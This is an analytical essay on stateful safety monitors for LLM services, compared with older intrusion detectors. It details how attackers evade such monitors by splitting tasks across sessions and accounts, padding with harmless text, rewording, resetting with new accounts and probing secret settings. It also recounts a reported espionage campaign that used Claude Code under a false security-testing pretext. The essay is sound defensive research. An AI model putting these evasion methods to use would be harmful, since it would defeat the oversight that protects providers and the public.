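Stored logs serve as a memory only if the monitor connects the entries. The log in the last row may also lack the harmless-looking early steps of an attack if logging starts only after a classifier becomes suspicious. An attack in which no single request looks suspicious may leave no log at all.

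Deletion after a fixed number of days is also a forgetting rule, but it runs on clock time, unlike pH's. An attacker who keeps good notes could in principle wait until a 30-day log is deleted and then continue, as in the pause that Ptacek and Newsham described for network connections. But a month is a long time for most attackers, and these policies contain no evidence that anyone has tried it. Anthropic's exception for flagged material preserves only evidence that already looked suspicious while it was in the log.

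### The espionage campaign of 2025

A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is strong evidence that attackers split up their work outside the laboratory too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the coding agent Claude Code against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

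The attackers' software tracked the progress of each attack, decided when to move to the next phase and combined results from many sessions. Claude wrote files listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the work done so far. With these files, the operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to another team. Ending a session therefore set them back very little, whereas a monitor limited to one session would have had to start again with a single innocent-looking task.

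Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They probably had to combine evidence from separate sessions, as Brown and colleagues describe, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts or say exactly what first alerted it. The attackers also sent several requests per second at times, which no human operator could do. This made them conspicuous, and a slower group might have stayed hidden for longer.

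### Connecting requests from different accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 doesn't require information about which accounts belong to the same attacker, because it clusters requests by content. After an ordinary monitor scores a request, another model converts the text into an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system adds the request to the cluster whose centre is closest to the embedding and adjusts that centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. An LLM judge then reviews the request if its score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal, or if its cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions.

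A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set limit and at least k earlier entries scored above a minimum. Suppose k is 3, the limit is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.3. Requests from three accounts score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. None of them would raise an alarm alone, but together they reach 1.35, so the judge reads the next request in that cluster alongside all three.

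The system has to check each request before the model answers, or the alarm comes too late. Comparing a request with every stored transcript would take too long, so the system compares it only with the cluster centres. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor.

Brown and colleagues hid their simulated attacks among harmless conversations, most of which came from coding agents. Both monitors in the table used GPT-4.1 mini. A single refusal made a harmless conversation count as a false positive.

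| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, more sensitive settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows are perhaps the best argument for the stateful monitor. The standard monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the stateful one to catch 85% of the attacks. The stateful monitor's advantage is smaller at low false positive rates and shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A large service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so these figures may be too optimistic for it.

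Recall can also overstate how well a monitor stops attacks, because an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and an attacker may be able to work around one refusal. At the more sensitive settings, however, the stateful monitor also caught attacks earlier. By the paper's measure of slow detections, it needed 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks.

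Splitting a task has a drawback for the attacker as well. In these tests, a weak model planned the attack and gave disguised pieces of it to a stronger one. Alone, the weak model solved none of ten hard security exercises. With ten helpers it solved 37%, but with twenty it solved 20%. Smaller pieces may be harder for a monitor to recognise, but they also seem harder to put back together. Ten exercises are too few to be sure of this.

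### What two months of attacks revealed

Six testers attacked successive versions of this monitor, using 1,159 user IDs and 2,985 sessions. They could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment, which a real attacker normally couldn't. They tried to mislead the judge with fake approvals, split tasks within a conversation or across accounts, and presented harmful work as ordinary engineering.

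The clustering depended too much on wording, such as file names, so parts of one attack ended up in separate clusters. Brown and colleagues therefore changed the system to look at a set of related clusters for each request instead of only the closest one.

To reduce the false alarms from old, ambiguous requests, the final version also removes duplicate entries and shows the judge the rest, starting with the most suspicious.

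These two repairs probably conflict. Looking at more clusters finds more pieces of an attack, but it also shows the judge more requests from unrelated people. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

Surprisingly, the monitor often benefited from testers' tendency to reuse variants of the same jailbreak, because it detected the similarity even after they switched to a new user ID. It flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions. Related material in the same conversation also increased flagging, but only up to a few thousand tokens. So a new account erases a monitor's record of the user, but the attacker may keep using similar jailbreaks. The monitor also flagged all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation, and 528 of the 644 in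 which they tried to mislead the judge.

### Privacy and wrong connections

A monitor that compares requests from all users has to store material from all of them, which reduces their privacy even though nearly all of the material is harmless. Brown and colleagues measured the false alarms but not the loss of privacy.

Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. The article also says that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, and that neither company has published its exact criteria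 for flagging.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the storage rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to expose its private test questions. Anthropic expected these objections. In a risk report quoted by Axios, it called the rule unpopular and a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but essential for catching attacks that span several requests. The rule also protects less traffic if customers move to a provider that stores nothing.

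Keeping the logs on the customer's side addresses part of the objection. Under OpenAI's plan, OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Under Anthropic's plan, flags go to the customer's staff, who can confirm misuse and clear false alarms. But the provider's software still has to read the text, wherever it is stored.

Separate storage could also make it harder to detect an attack spread over several customers, unless the provider compares a signal between them. It could compare shingles, which are usually short overlapping fragments of text. Google Cloud says it may create anonymised shingles from logs of Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Shingles reveal less than full transcripts and match near-copies well, but they would probably miss the same task in different words, a problem embeddings also have.

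Sending flags to the customer works well against a thief who has stolen an employee's credentials, but badly if the customer is the attacker, who then receives the warning. Checking who may join such a scheme is therefore part of the defence. Stronger identity checks would also make new accounts more expensive, as Brown and colleagues suggest, but honest users would have to hand over more personal information.

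The monitor can also harm people by linking them to strangers. One example of the traffic that Brown and colleagues simulated in 2026 had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% means refusals in about 400 of the harmless conversations, and a rate of 4.30% means refusals in about 1,170. A single refusal is a nuisance, but someone who loses an account can also lose their work.

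Wrong connections between sessions will probably affect some groups of users more than others. The judge treats attack steps repeated across sessions as much stronger evidence than steps repeated within one session. A class of security students working on the same exercise would produce this pattern, and so might a team of engineers fixing the same flaw. The experiment's policy treated hacking-contest exercises as forbidden, and the judge's instructions included a warning that the policy "may itself cause harm through false positives". A real service would need a narrower policy and a judge that can distinguish a class exercise from an attack campaign.

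Someone who is wrongly flagged also needs a way to object. OpenAI lets business customers investigate an alert in their own records and share relevant information if they want to appeal. This is sensible, but appealing may require a customer to give up some of the privacy the system was meant to protect. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover people on ordinary ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic already stores its consumer users' conversations.

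## How far does the comparison with intrusion detectors hold?

Three of the main predictions about LLM monitors are that evidence fades, that padding outweighs it, and that a reset removes it. All three come at least partly from much simpler systems. Unlike the intrusion detector pH, an LLM monitor reads free text, often runs on servers the attacker can't inspect, and has usually learned from examples of attacks. Some of these differences make the predictions less likely to hold, while others make them more likely to.

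### The cost of padding

Deliberately making a system call that fails has almost no downside for an attacker, so Wagner and Soto could use as much padding as they needed. Harmless text is more of a burden, because the target LLM has to process it too.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) studied this burden in five fairly small models with public weights. In its main example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the raw score for "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If the scores of other words stay the same, these drops cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third and a tenth of their original value, respectively.

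A longer input can make a model less accurate even when the added length contains nothing distracting. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy usually fell when only blank space was added. Exceptions included a Gemini model that did 8.6% better on a set of maths problems at 30,000 tokens.

More capable models seem to lose less performance when requests are disguised to get past safeguards. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had found no such advantage, but it tested an older generation of models. Most of the disguises did more than add harmless text, so plain padding probably reduces performance less than these figures suggest. However,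 a preliminary test on an agent's task found an average loss of 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. This loss therefore weakens the padding prediction only slightly for single questions to a strong model, but perhaps considerably for long tasks.

Padding in a different conversation doesn't weaken the prediction, because the target never reads it alongside the attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The reseller mixed attempts to copy Claude's abilities with unrelated customers' requests, which made the copying harder to detect. Those customers presumably paid for their requests, so the padding may have earned the reseller money. If a monitor judges an account by its overall activity, padding could be as easy to add as a failed system call.

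### Different words for the same request

Language gives an attacker far more room for variation than a table of about 200 system calls. A ten-word sentence with three acceptable choices for each word can be written in 59,049 (3¹⁰) ways. But an LLM monitor can recognise that two sentences mean the same thing, whereas pH treated system calls as unrelated symbols even when they had the same effect.

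Guardrails don't yet do this reliably. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small LLM reword answers and gave the new versions to six open guardrails. Of the answers a guardrail had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one rewording that it rated safe. The same LLM checked that its rewordings kept the original meaning, so it may have missed changes that made some of the new verdicts correct.

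Training the guardrails to give every version the same score reduced the rate of changed verdicts, averaged over three levels of confidence, from 28–51% to 7–25%. The improvement only partly carried over to styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. In those styles, Granite Guardian became less consistent on answers it had confidently rated safe.

There is reason to expect further improvement, because the target still has to understand the attacker's wording. A monitor as capable as the target, with the same context, should be able to understand it too. But many monitors are smaller than the models they watch or have lost some of the context.

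An LLM monitor's ability to recognise meaning weakens the reset prediction most, because the monitor can connect a returning attacker's requests by their content. Brown and colleagues found this when testers changed user IDs. This ability helps less against fading, since a monitor can't interpret evidence it no longer has.

### What the attacker can find out

Wagner and Soto had pH's source code and could search on their own machine for an attack that it would miss, where nobody at the target would have noticed the failed attempts. They also didn't need the target's complete record of normal behaviour. If an attacker builds the attack only from sequences they know the detector accepts, it doesn't matter what else the record contains.

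An attacker has to test a hosted LLM monitor on the live service. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends treating near-copies of refused requests as a warning sign, so these tests can expose the attacker. A monitor's memory is especially hard to study this way, because each test takes a whole conversation and reveals little more than whether the monitor blocked it. If the provider instead reviews conversations afterwards, the attacker may learn nothing until they are banned.

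Determined attackers experiment anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Zhu and colleagues report that attacks developed without inside access to Anthropic's classifiers got past them in at least 92% of tests. Neither case involved working out how a monitor forgets, which would probably take longer.

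None of this protects an operator who uses an open-weight guardrail such as Qwen3Guard without changing it, because anyone can download the model and study it offline, much as Wagner and Soto studied pH. The fading prediction is therefore somewhat less likely to hold for private monitors than for public ones.

### What happens after detection

pH slowed a suspicious program down, while an LLM provider can end a user's access altogether. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but this doesn't measure how many bans were mistaken, since most banned users never appealed.

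A ban probably stops many casual attackers, but organised ones plan for it. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The operators wanted Claude's answers as training data. Each exchange was useful by itself, so losing an account did them little harm. An attacker who guides an agent through a long intrusion loses more from a ban, although saved notes reduce the loss.

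A new account also doesn't remove every link to the old one. Anthropic connected accounts in earlier campaigns through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and internet addresses. The network monitors of the 1990s had much less information, mainly a source address that the attacker could often forge. This makes the reset prediction weaker for LLM services, at least where the provider combines such records with its text monitoring.

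Stolen accounts help attackers. In one case, an attacker used a company's stolen API key, which gives software access to the model, for about three weeks. The key would have come with a legitimate customer's history, which could delay an alarm as the credit that scanners earned with TRW did. Anthropic doesn't say whether the history delayed an alarm in this case.

Attackers can also switch targets. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese lab Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cybersecurity skills after its safeguards interfered. They switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Making attacks harder can therefore protect one service while shifting the attacks to another.

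### Learning from attacks

pH learned only what was normal, so an attacker had to build the padding from sequences that the program had already produced. Most guardrails learn from labelled examples of both safe and unsafe text. Pramod and colleagues describe Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard as classifiers that read a policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe", and that often depend on a fixed list of harms. The versions they tested had no category for an agent that follows injected instructions.

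This gives the attacker a much wider choice of padding, because almost any harmless text will do. It also means a new kind of attack may pass without any padding. Wagner and Soto left detectors that look for known attacks out of their study because they considered them too easy to evade with small changes. An LLM generalises from its examples much better than those detectors did, so the comparison with them is probably too pessimistic.

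A guardrail trained to recognise harm can detect a harmful passage wherever it appears. pH did not assess harm, so attackers could hide a dangerous system call among familiar ones. Against an LLM monitor, padding has to draw attention away from the harmful passage or push the whole verdict towards "safe". The attacks that diluted UNICORN's summaries are therefore a closer precedent for padding than the FTP server attack.

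The older record may also understate the danger. Inoue and Somayaji played down mimicry mainly because few attackers control the calls, a reason that carries little weight when an LLM user writes every request. They also noted that few organisations had adopted anomaly detectors, because of false alarms and the need for training. Real attackers therefore had little reason to evade such detectors, so the lack of recorded evasions isn't evidence that evasion was too difficult. LLM monitors, by contrast, are already in wide use, and attackers are adapting to them.

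### Why the search doesn't work on a neural monitor

Wagner and Soto could prove that some attacks had no version that would evade the detector, because the detector was small and they had a written description of each attack. Nobody has such a small detector or such a description for a neural monitor that reads free text.

DeepContext's recurrent network shows the problem of size. Like pH, the network can be in only a finite number of states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. But if each of the 6,144 numbers in its hidden state takes 16 bits, it has up to 2⁹⁸³⁰⁴ possible states, compared with a few thousand for pH's automaton.

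Transformers raise the same difficulty. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether a program can tell if a given transformer accepts any input, which is a simpler question than whether it accepts a hidden attack. They proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case for one idealised class of transformers. If the transformer uses limited-precision numbers, as on real computers, a program can always find the answer, but the time needed grows exponentially in the worst cases. A particular monitor might be easier to analyse, and the proofs don't rule out methods that sometimes fail to give an answer.

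Describing the attack is no easier. The search needs the set of all texts that would achieve the attacker's purpose, but harmful behaviour has no natural definition over text, as Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. Even with system calls, Wagner and Soto's first description of the attack was too narrow.

Kezins and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by checking only a classifier's last layer. They recorded the numbers that reach this layer for 10,000 harmful texts, drew a box around them, and calculated the lowest score anywhere in the box. Suppose the layer receives two numbers, x and y, the score is 2x − y, and the classifier flags any score above 0. Two harmful texts produce (1, 0) and (3, 4), which both score 2, so the classifier flags them. The box around them also contains (1, 4), which scores −2, so the check reports that the classifier would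 not flag everything in the box.

The researchers found holes in every box for all three classifiers they tested. But they couldn't turn a hole back into text, so there may be no message that reaches it. A box without holes wouldn't prove much either, because harmful texts can fall outside it. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful texts. The method also doesn't cover what happens to a monitor's memory over several turns.

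In practice, testers can only try a sample of attacks. One success proves that a hidden version exists, but failure proves much less. If 1,000 attempts drawn at random from a collection all fail, the success rate for that collection is probably below 0.3%. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker who made 12,000 attempts would still expect 36 successes. The attacker may also use techniques that aren't in the collection, and can learn from each failure. So a defender can't rule out any of the three predictions by testing alone, though an attacker also can't use the quick, exhaustive search that worked against pH.

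### The three predictions compared

The historical record supports some versions of each prediction better than others. The last column is a judgement about which difference matters most, since no experiment has compared the differences.

| Prediction | Strength of the historical precedent | Difference most likely to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fading: an attacker can outlast the monitor's memory | Strong for windows and fading scores, where arithmetic shows what gets through. Weak for learned forgetting, which the older studies did not test with mimicry. | Knowledge: a hosted monitor's forgetting rule is private, and experiments to discover it can cost the attacker accounts. |
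| Padding: harmless material can outweigh the evidence | Moderate. Dilution hid attacks from UNICORN, but padding worked differently against pH. | Training: a monitor that has learned to recognise harm can notice a harmful passage among normal ones. |
| Reset: an attacker can make the monitor start again without its evidence | Strong where the monitor forgets but the protected system remembers, as with false resets against China's internet filter. Moderate for new accounts, which resemble a scanner's extra source addresses. | Meaning: a monitor can connect similar requests across sessions and accounts. |

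## Which design lessons carry over from intrusion detection?

Wagner and Soto ended their study of mimicry with three suggestions for designers, which they did not test. A detector should record which system calls a program attempts, which of them fail, and with what error. It should examine the arguments of each call. Its model of normal behaviour should be as small and precise as possible, because attackers can copy anything it accepts.

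Designers of network monitors gave advice about ambiguous traffic and lost records. Most of it has a counterpart for LLM monitors, but researchers have tested only some of these counterparts.

### Reading replies and results

An intrusion detector that records errors can spot failed system calls that an attacker adds as padding. An LLM monitor can get similar information from the model's replies and the results of an agent's actions. For example, if two people ask the same questions about a dangerous chemical, the harm depends partly on how much detail the model gives each of them.

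*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called TurnGate that is built around this idea. TurnGate reads each of the model's replies, together with the conversation so far, before the user receives it. It is meant to block the first reply that would complete the information a capable person needs to cause the harm. Blocking earlier may interrupt someone harmless, and blocking later leaves the user with that information.

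TurnGate uses a small model with four billion parameters, trained on conversations about chemistry and computer security. An automated attacker produced the harmful conversations by adapting its questions to the answers it received. The harmless conversations used similar technical language, so they were hard to tell from the harmful ones. The table shows results on conversations that started from new questions.

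| Monitor | Harmless conversations completed | Harmful ones missed | Stopped too early | Stopped at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 65% | 41% | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2, messages and replies | 83% | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| TurnGate's base model without the training, messages and replies | 75% | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| TurnGate | 83% | 18% | 41% | 41% |

TurnGate is clearly the best of these, but the table doesn't show that reading the replies made it the best. GPT-5.2 missed more harm when it read the replies than when it read only the user's messages, although its instructions were different and it also interrupted fewer harmless users. Training made a large difference, and the main comparison has no version of TurnGate trained without the replies, which would have separated the effect of training from the effect of reading replies.

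TurnGate was also much weaker against persistent attackers. An attacker that adapted to the answers succeeded 26% of the time with five tries per goal and almost 68% of the time with 25 tries. One likely reason is that TurnGate reads only what the user has received. After a block, the attacker can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another question, and the record no longer contains the failed attempt.

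A monitor could keep the blocked messages and compare them with new ones. Corll includes a similar rule for messages within a conversation. If at least three pairs of consecutive messages share more than half of their three-word sequences, the score rises by 0.7, which is enough for a block. This rule should catch near-copies but not an attacker who rewords each attempt.

Anthropic's evidence is closer to everyday use. In the company's older system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the reply by itself. Attackers could get the model to answer in terms that looked harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply as the model writes it, alongside the rest of the conversation.

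Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one in 226,000, about half the rate. These counts are so small that if the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the new one would still have done at least this well about a quarter of the time. A later version that also read exchanges had 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the new system, which makes the improvement more believable.

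The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair of classifiers, but it refused fewer ordinary requests (0.038% instead of 0.073%). Checking a complete reply before delivery, as TurnGate does, also makes the user wait for the whole reply. A monitor that reads web pages or other tool results may encounter instructions written to mislead it.

Neither study covers the results of an agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues provide the closest evidence. In their test, judging an agent's actions exposed injected instructions that judging the requests had missed. Failed connections revealed network scanners, and repeated "access denied" errors may similarly reveal an agent probing for a way in. Using such errors as evidence is untested for LLM monitors.

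### Giving the monitor the same text as the model

A network normaliser rewrote ambiguous traffic so that the monitor and the receiver would read it the same way. The simplest counterpart for an LLM is to assemble the model's input once and give the monitor an exact copy, with the same cut-off point, summary and attached files. This should prevent desynchronisation within a conversation, but its benefit is untested, and the monitor has to process as much text as the model.

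Rewriting the text is riskier. If a service removes invisible characters before the model and monitor read a message, it can garble Persian and several Indian scripts, which use those characters to join or separate letters correctly. If it decodes encoded passages, it may change data that a programmer needs left exactly as it is. Putting every message into plain words would make the text easier to judge but would ruin any request for proofreading.

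Handley and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Network Intrusion Detection*. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many machines may pass it on. If the counter is low, the monitor can't be sure the packet will reach the receiver. Raising the counter removes the doubt but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that uses low counters on purpose. Handley and colleagues thought designers tended to undervalue such legitimate uses, and left the choice to each site.

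They also discussed a method that doesn't change the traffic. Some computers delete a character when the user presses Backspace and others when the user presses Delete. If it's unclear which kind is receiving the traffic, a monitor can follow both interpretations, one of which will be right. An LLM monitor could similarly score a passage both as written and decoded, and use the higher score. This works only if there are few ambiguities, because ten passages with two readings each produce 1,024 combinations.

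A third option is to put the monitor inside the machine it protects. Handley and colleagues set this aside because an organisation would have to install and manage a monitor on every computer. That objection is much weaker for an LLM provider, which runs only a few models. A probe reads the model's internal activity, so it always works from the text the model received, but it can't recover anything that has dropped out of the model's context.

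Cunningham and colleagues have good evidence for probes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, a probe combined with a small separate classifier let fewer attacks through than two separate classifiers did. The probe seems to make different mistakes from the classifiers, so each can catch some of what the other misses. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. A business that rents a model usually can't use this method because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

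### Combining several memories

A maximum and a sum of the highest scores both withstand padding, but they catch different attacks. Suppose one monitor raises an alarm when any turn reaches 0.8, and another when the three highest scores add up to 1.5. A single mistaken score of 0.95 triggers the first monitor but not the second, because two ordinary turns at 0.05 bring the sum to only 1.05. Three turns at 0.6 trigger only the second, however much ordinary conversation separates them.

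Summing the top scores is also safer than giving a judge a list of the top-ranked records. An attacker can push evidence off that list with harmless decoys that look suspicious, as happened to ProvDetector. Decoys can only raise the sum, although they make the resulting alarm harder to interpret.

Neither rule detects a long series of slightly suspicious turns, so it makes sense to run memories with different timescales side by side. The table below uses invented numbers for a customer with a long history, whose ordinary turns score 0.05 on average. The first memory checks each turn alone. The second keeps a running total that subtracts 0.1 per turn and can't fall below zero. The third adds up the scores from the last 1,000 turns, which normally come to 50. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and vary independently, a sum of 59.5 is three standard deviations above normal.

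| Attack | Single turn, alarm at 0.8 | Running total, alarm at 3 | Last 1,000 turns, alarm above 59.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn at 0.9 | Turn 1 | No alarm | No alarm |
| Every turn at 0.29 | No alarm | Turn 16 | Turn 40 |
| One turn at 0.29, then four ordinary turns, repeated | No alarm | No alarm | Turn 196 |
| Every turn at 0.055 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Each memory catches something that another misses or catches late, but using them together produces more false alarms. If each memory flags 1% of harmless customers, the three together can flag up to 3%, so the designer has to make each one less sensitive or accept the extra false alarms.

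There is little evidence yet that this combination helps an LLM monitor. *HRGuard* (2026), a monitor for manipulation in conversations, combines a limit on each turn with a fading total that keeps 85% of its value each turn. Versions with only one of the two behaved about the same as the full version. But most alarms came by the second turn, so the fading total had almost no chance to affect the results. A fair test would need attacks that develop over dozens of turns.

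The evidence for using a maximum is much stronger, since doing so largely stopped the Gemini probes from missing attacks in long texts. But Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

No rule for combining scores can help if the scores are wrong. Corll also tested two sets of attacks written in innocuous language. The monitor, which searches for suspicious phrases, caught none of them with either averaging or the new formula.

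### When the record is missing

A monitor can lose its record when it is updated, as well as in the routine restarts that Paxson described for network monitors. A newly trained version of a recurrent network can't use the old version's hidden state, so it has to reread the conversation or start without that history.

If the monitor continues without a record, it treats someone halfway through an attack as a new user. If it blocks every conversation that lacks a record, it mostly interrupts harmless people, as the TCP scrubber would have done after a restart. The monitor can avoid both problems by rebuilding the record from a reliable source, if it has one.

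In *Cold start for TCP*, the normaliser accepted information about connections it had lost track of only from the side it trusted, and held back the outsider's data in the meantime. An LLM monitor could similarly recover lost state from the provider's own logs or the text in the model's current context. Many applications send the full conversation with every request, so the monitor can reread it and recalculate its scores.

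The user's software may have removed an incriminating turn from the conversation text. The monitor and the model then still receive the same text, but it no longer contains the evidence. The service therefore needs to store past alarms and refusals where the user can't edit them.

While the monitor rebuilds the record, it can restrict actions that would be hard to undo and allow the rest. For example, a support agent could keep answering questions but not send money. This seems the best compromise for most agents, though it is untested for LLM monitors. It suits chatbots less well because a dangerous answer can't be taken back.

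### Does secrecy add security?

Attackers usually learn how a popular detector works, but each installation can still keep some details to itself. In 2006, Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, proposed a random secret for a detector that examines the contents of network packets. Anagram stores the short runs of bytes that occur in normal traffic. It then scores a packet by the share of its runs that are new:

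score = N_new / T

where N_new is the number of new runs and T is the total. Normal-looking padding raises T and lowers the score. When the researchers padded attacks with long addresses from the target website, Anagram still caught them, because 15% to 20% of the runs had to contain attack code. A more skilful attacker might do better.

A further defence was to divide each packet into two parts according to a secret pattern, score the parts separately and use the higher score. Suppose 10 of 100 runs are new, so the whole packet scores 10%. If the pattern puts 50 runs in each part and 8 of the new ones fall into the same part, that part scores 16%. Attackers could avoid this higher score by spreading the new runs evenly between the parts, but they would have to guess the pattern because it is secret.

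On average, the secret pattern caused about as many false alarms as scoring whole packets, but some patterns caused considerably more than others. Wang and colleagues measured these false alarms on existing attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much harder the pattern made evasion. They did report that a more resource-intensive version, with a separate model for each part, stopped a mimicry attack on their older detector, PAYL.

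The Anagram paper also considers an attacker who puts a single instruction in each packet and fills the rest with normal data. To catch every such packet, Anagram would have to flag 10% to 25% of all traffic. The paper suggests sending flagged packets to a slower, more closely monitored server instead of blocking them.

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) defended secrets of this kind with the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. They gave each installation of their detector its own key. Ali, Ashfaq and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Science of Anomaly Detection System Evasion*, argued that attackers who watch a network can estimate a detector's settings, and also proposed randomisation with a key.

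A secret key protects a detector less than the comparison with cryptography suggests, because every verdict can reveal something about the key. Researchers later showed that an attacker who could query Anagram and observe its verdicts could work out its secret. Another detector's secret key was very easy to recover under similar conditions. A fixed secret therefore mostly delays an attacker, unless the attacker gets no feedback or loses something with each attempt.

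If the monitor instead makes a fresh random choice each time, an attacker can't predict the next one from past verdicts. Suppose a stronger model reviews a random 20% of an agent's steps. An attack with ten recognisable steps has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping review, but an attack with only one such step has an 80% chance. Even an attacker who knows this rule in full has to take that risk. Both kinds of secrecy are untested for stateful LLM monitors, and random verdicts would also make it harder for operators to reproduce mistakes.

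### Several checks, and limits on each step

A monitor can check a request before the model answers, a reply before the user reads it, and an action before it takes effect. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks the user's intent, the context and the consistency of the conversation before the model answers, and then checks the reply. Any of the four checks can block.

When a monitor checks replies matters as much as how many checks it runs. *THRD* (2026) evaluates each reply only after sending it and uses the result at the next turn, on the grounds that a single partly helpful reply rarely does all the harm. That may be true early in an attack, but if a reply contains the last piece the attacker needs, the attacker may not take another turn, and the result would go unused.

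Extra checks help most if they make different mistakes. If two checks each miss 20% of attacks independently, together they miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Several checks by the same LLM with similar instructions are probably closer to the second case.

Running every check on every message would also take a lot of computation, so some systems use a cascade. In Anthropic's final version, a probe monitors all exchanges and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. This cascade used 3.5% as much computation as the company's older system and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which a probe sent the 8% of cases it was least sure about to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margin was uncertain.

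These results are encouraging, but a cascade misses any attack that its first stage classifies as harmless, because the better monitor never receives it.

Some attacks will get through, so designers should also limit what a single undetected step can do. Wagner and Soto noted that a few system calls are especially valuable to attackers. The call that starts another program, for example, lets an attacker run anything on the machine. pH blocked that call for processes that had behaved too strangely. For an LLM agent, the equivalent might be sending money, deleting files or changing someone's password.

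The exploit that Wagner and Soto studied also shows that weak limits don't last. It tried to break out of the restricted area of the file system whether or not the victim used one, and the same code appeared in many unrelated exploits. Once the restriction became common, attackers built a way around it into their standard tools. An instruction in an agent's prompt not to refund more than €50 is probably a similarly weak limit. A payment system that rejects larger refunds is much stronger, because no conversation can change it. For LLM agents, no one has tested how well such limits make up for a monitor's forgetting.

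### A design for a customer-service agent

An online shop's agent might look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue refunds. This narrow job makes it easier to follow Wagner and Soto's advice about using a small, precise model of normal behaviour. If the shop gives the agent no other tools, any request to run a program or email a stranger will fail.

The service assembles the agent's input once and sends the monitor an exact copy. Before each reply or action takes effect, a lightweight monitor scores it together with the conversation and passes uncertain cases to a stronger LLM. The scores go into the three memories from the earlier table. The running total is kept per conversation, and the total over 1,000 turns is kept per customer account. Past refunds and blocked requests are also stored with the account, in the shop's order system.

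The payment system sends a refund to staff if it is over €50, or if it would bring the customer's total for the month above €100 or the shop's total for the day above €2,000. If the monitor loses its record, all refunds go to staff until it has rebuilt the record from the shop's own data. A stronger model also reviews a random 5% of finished conversations.

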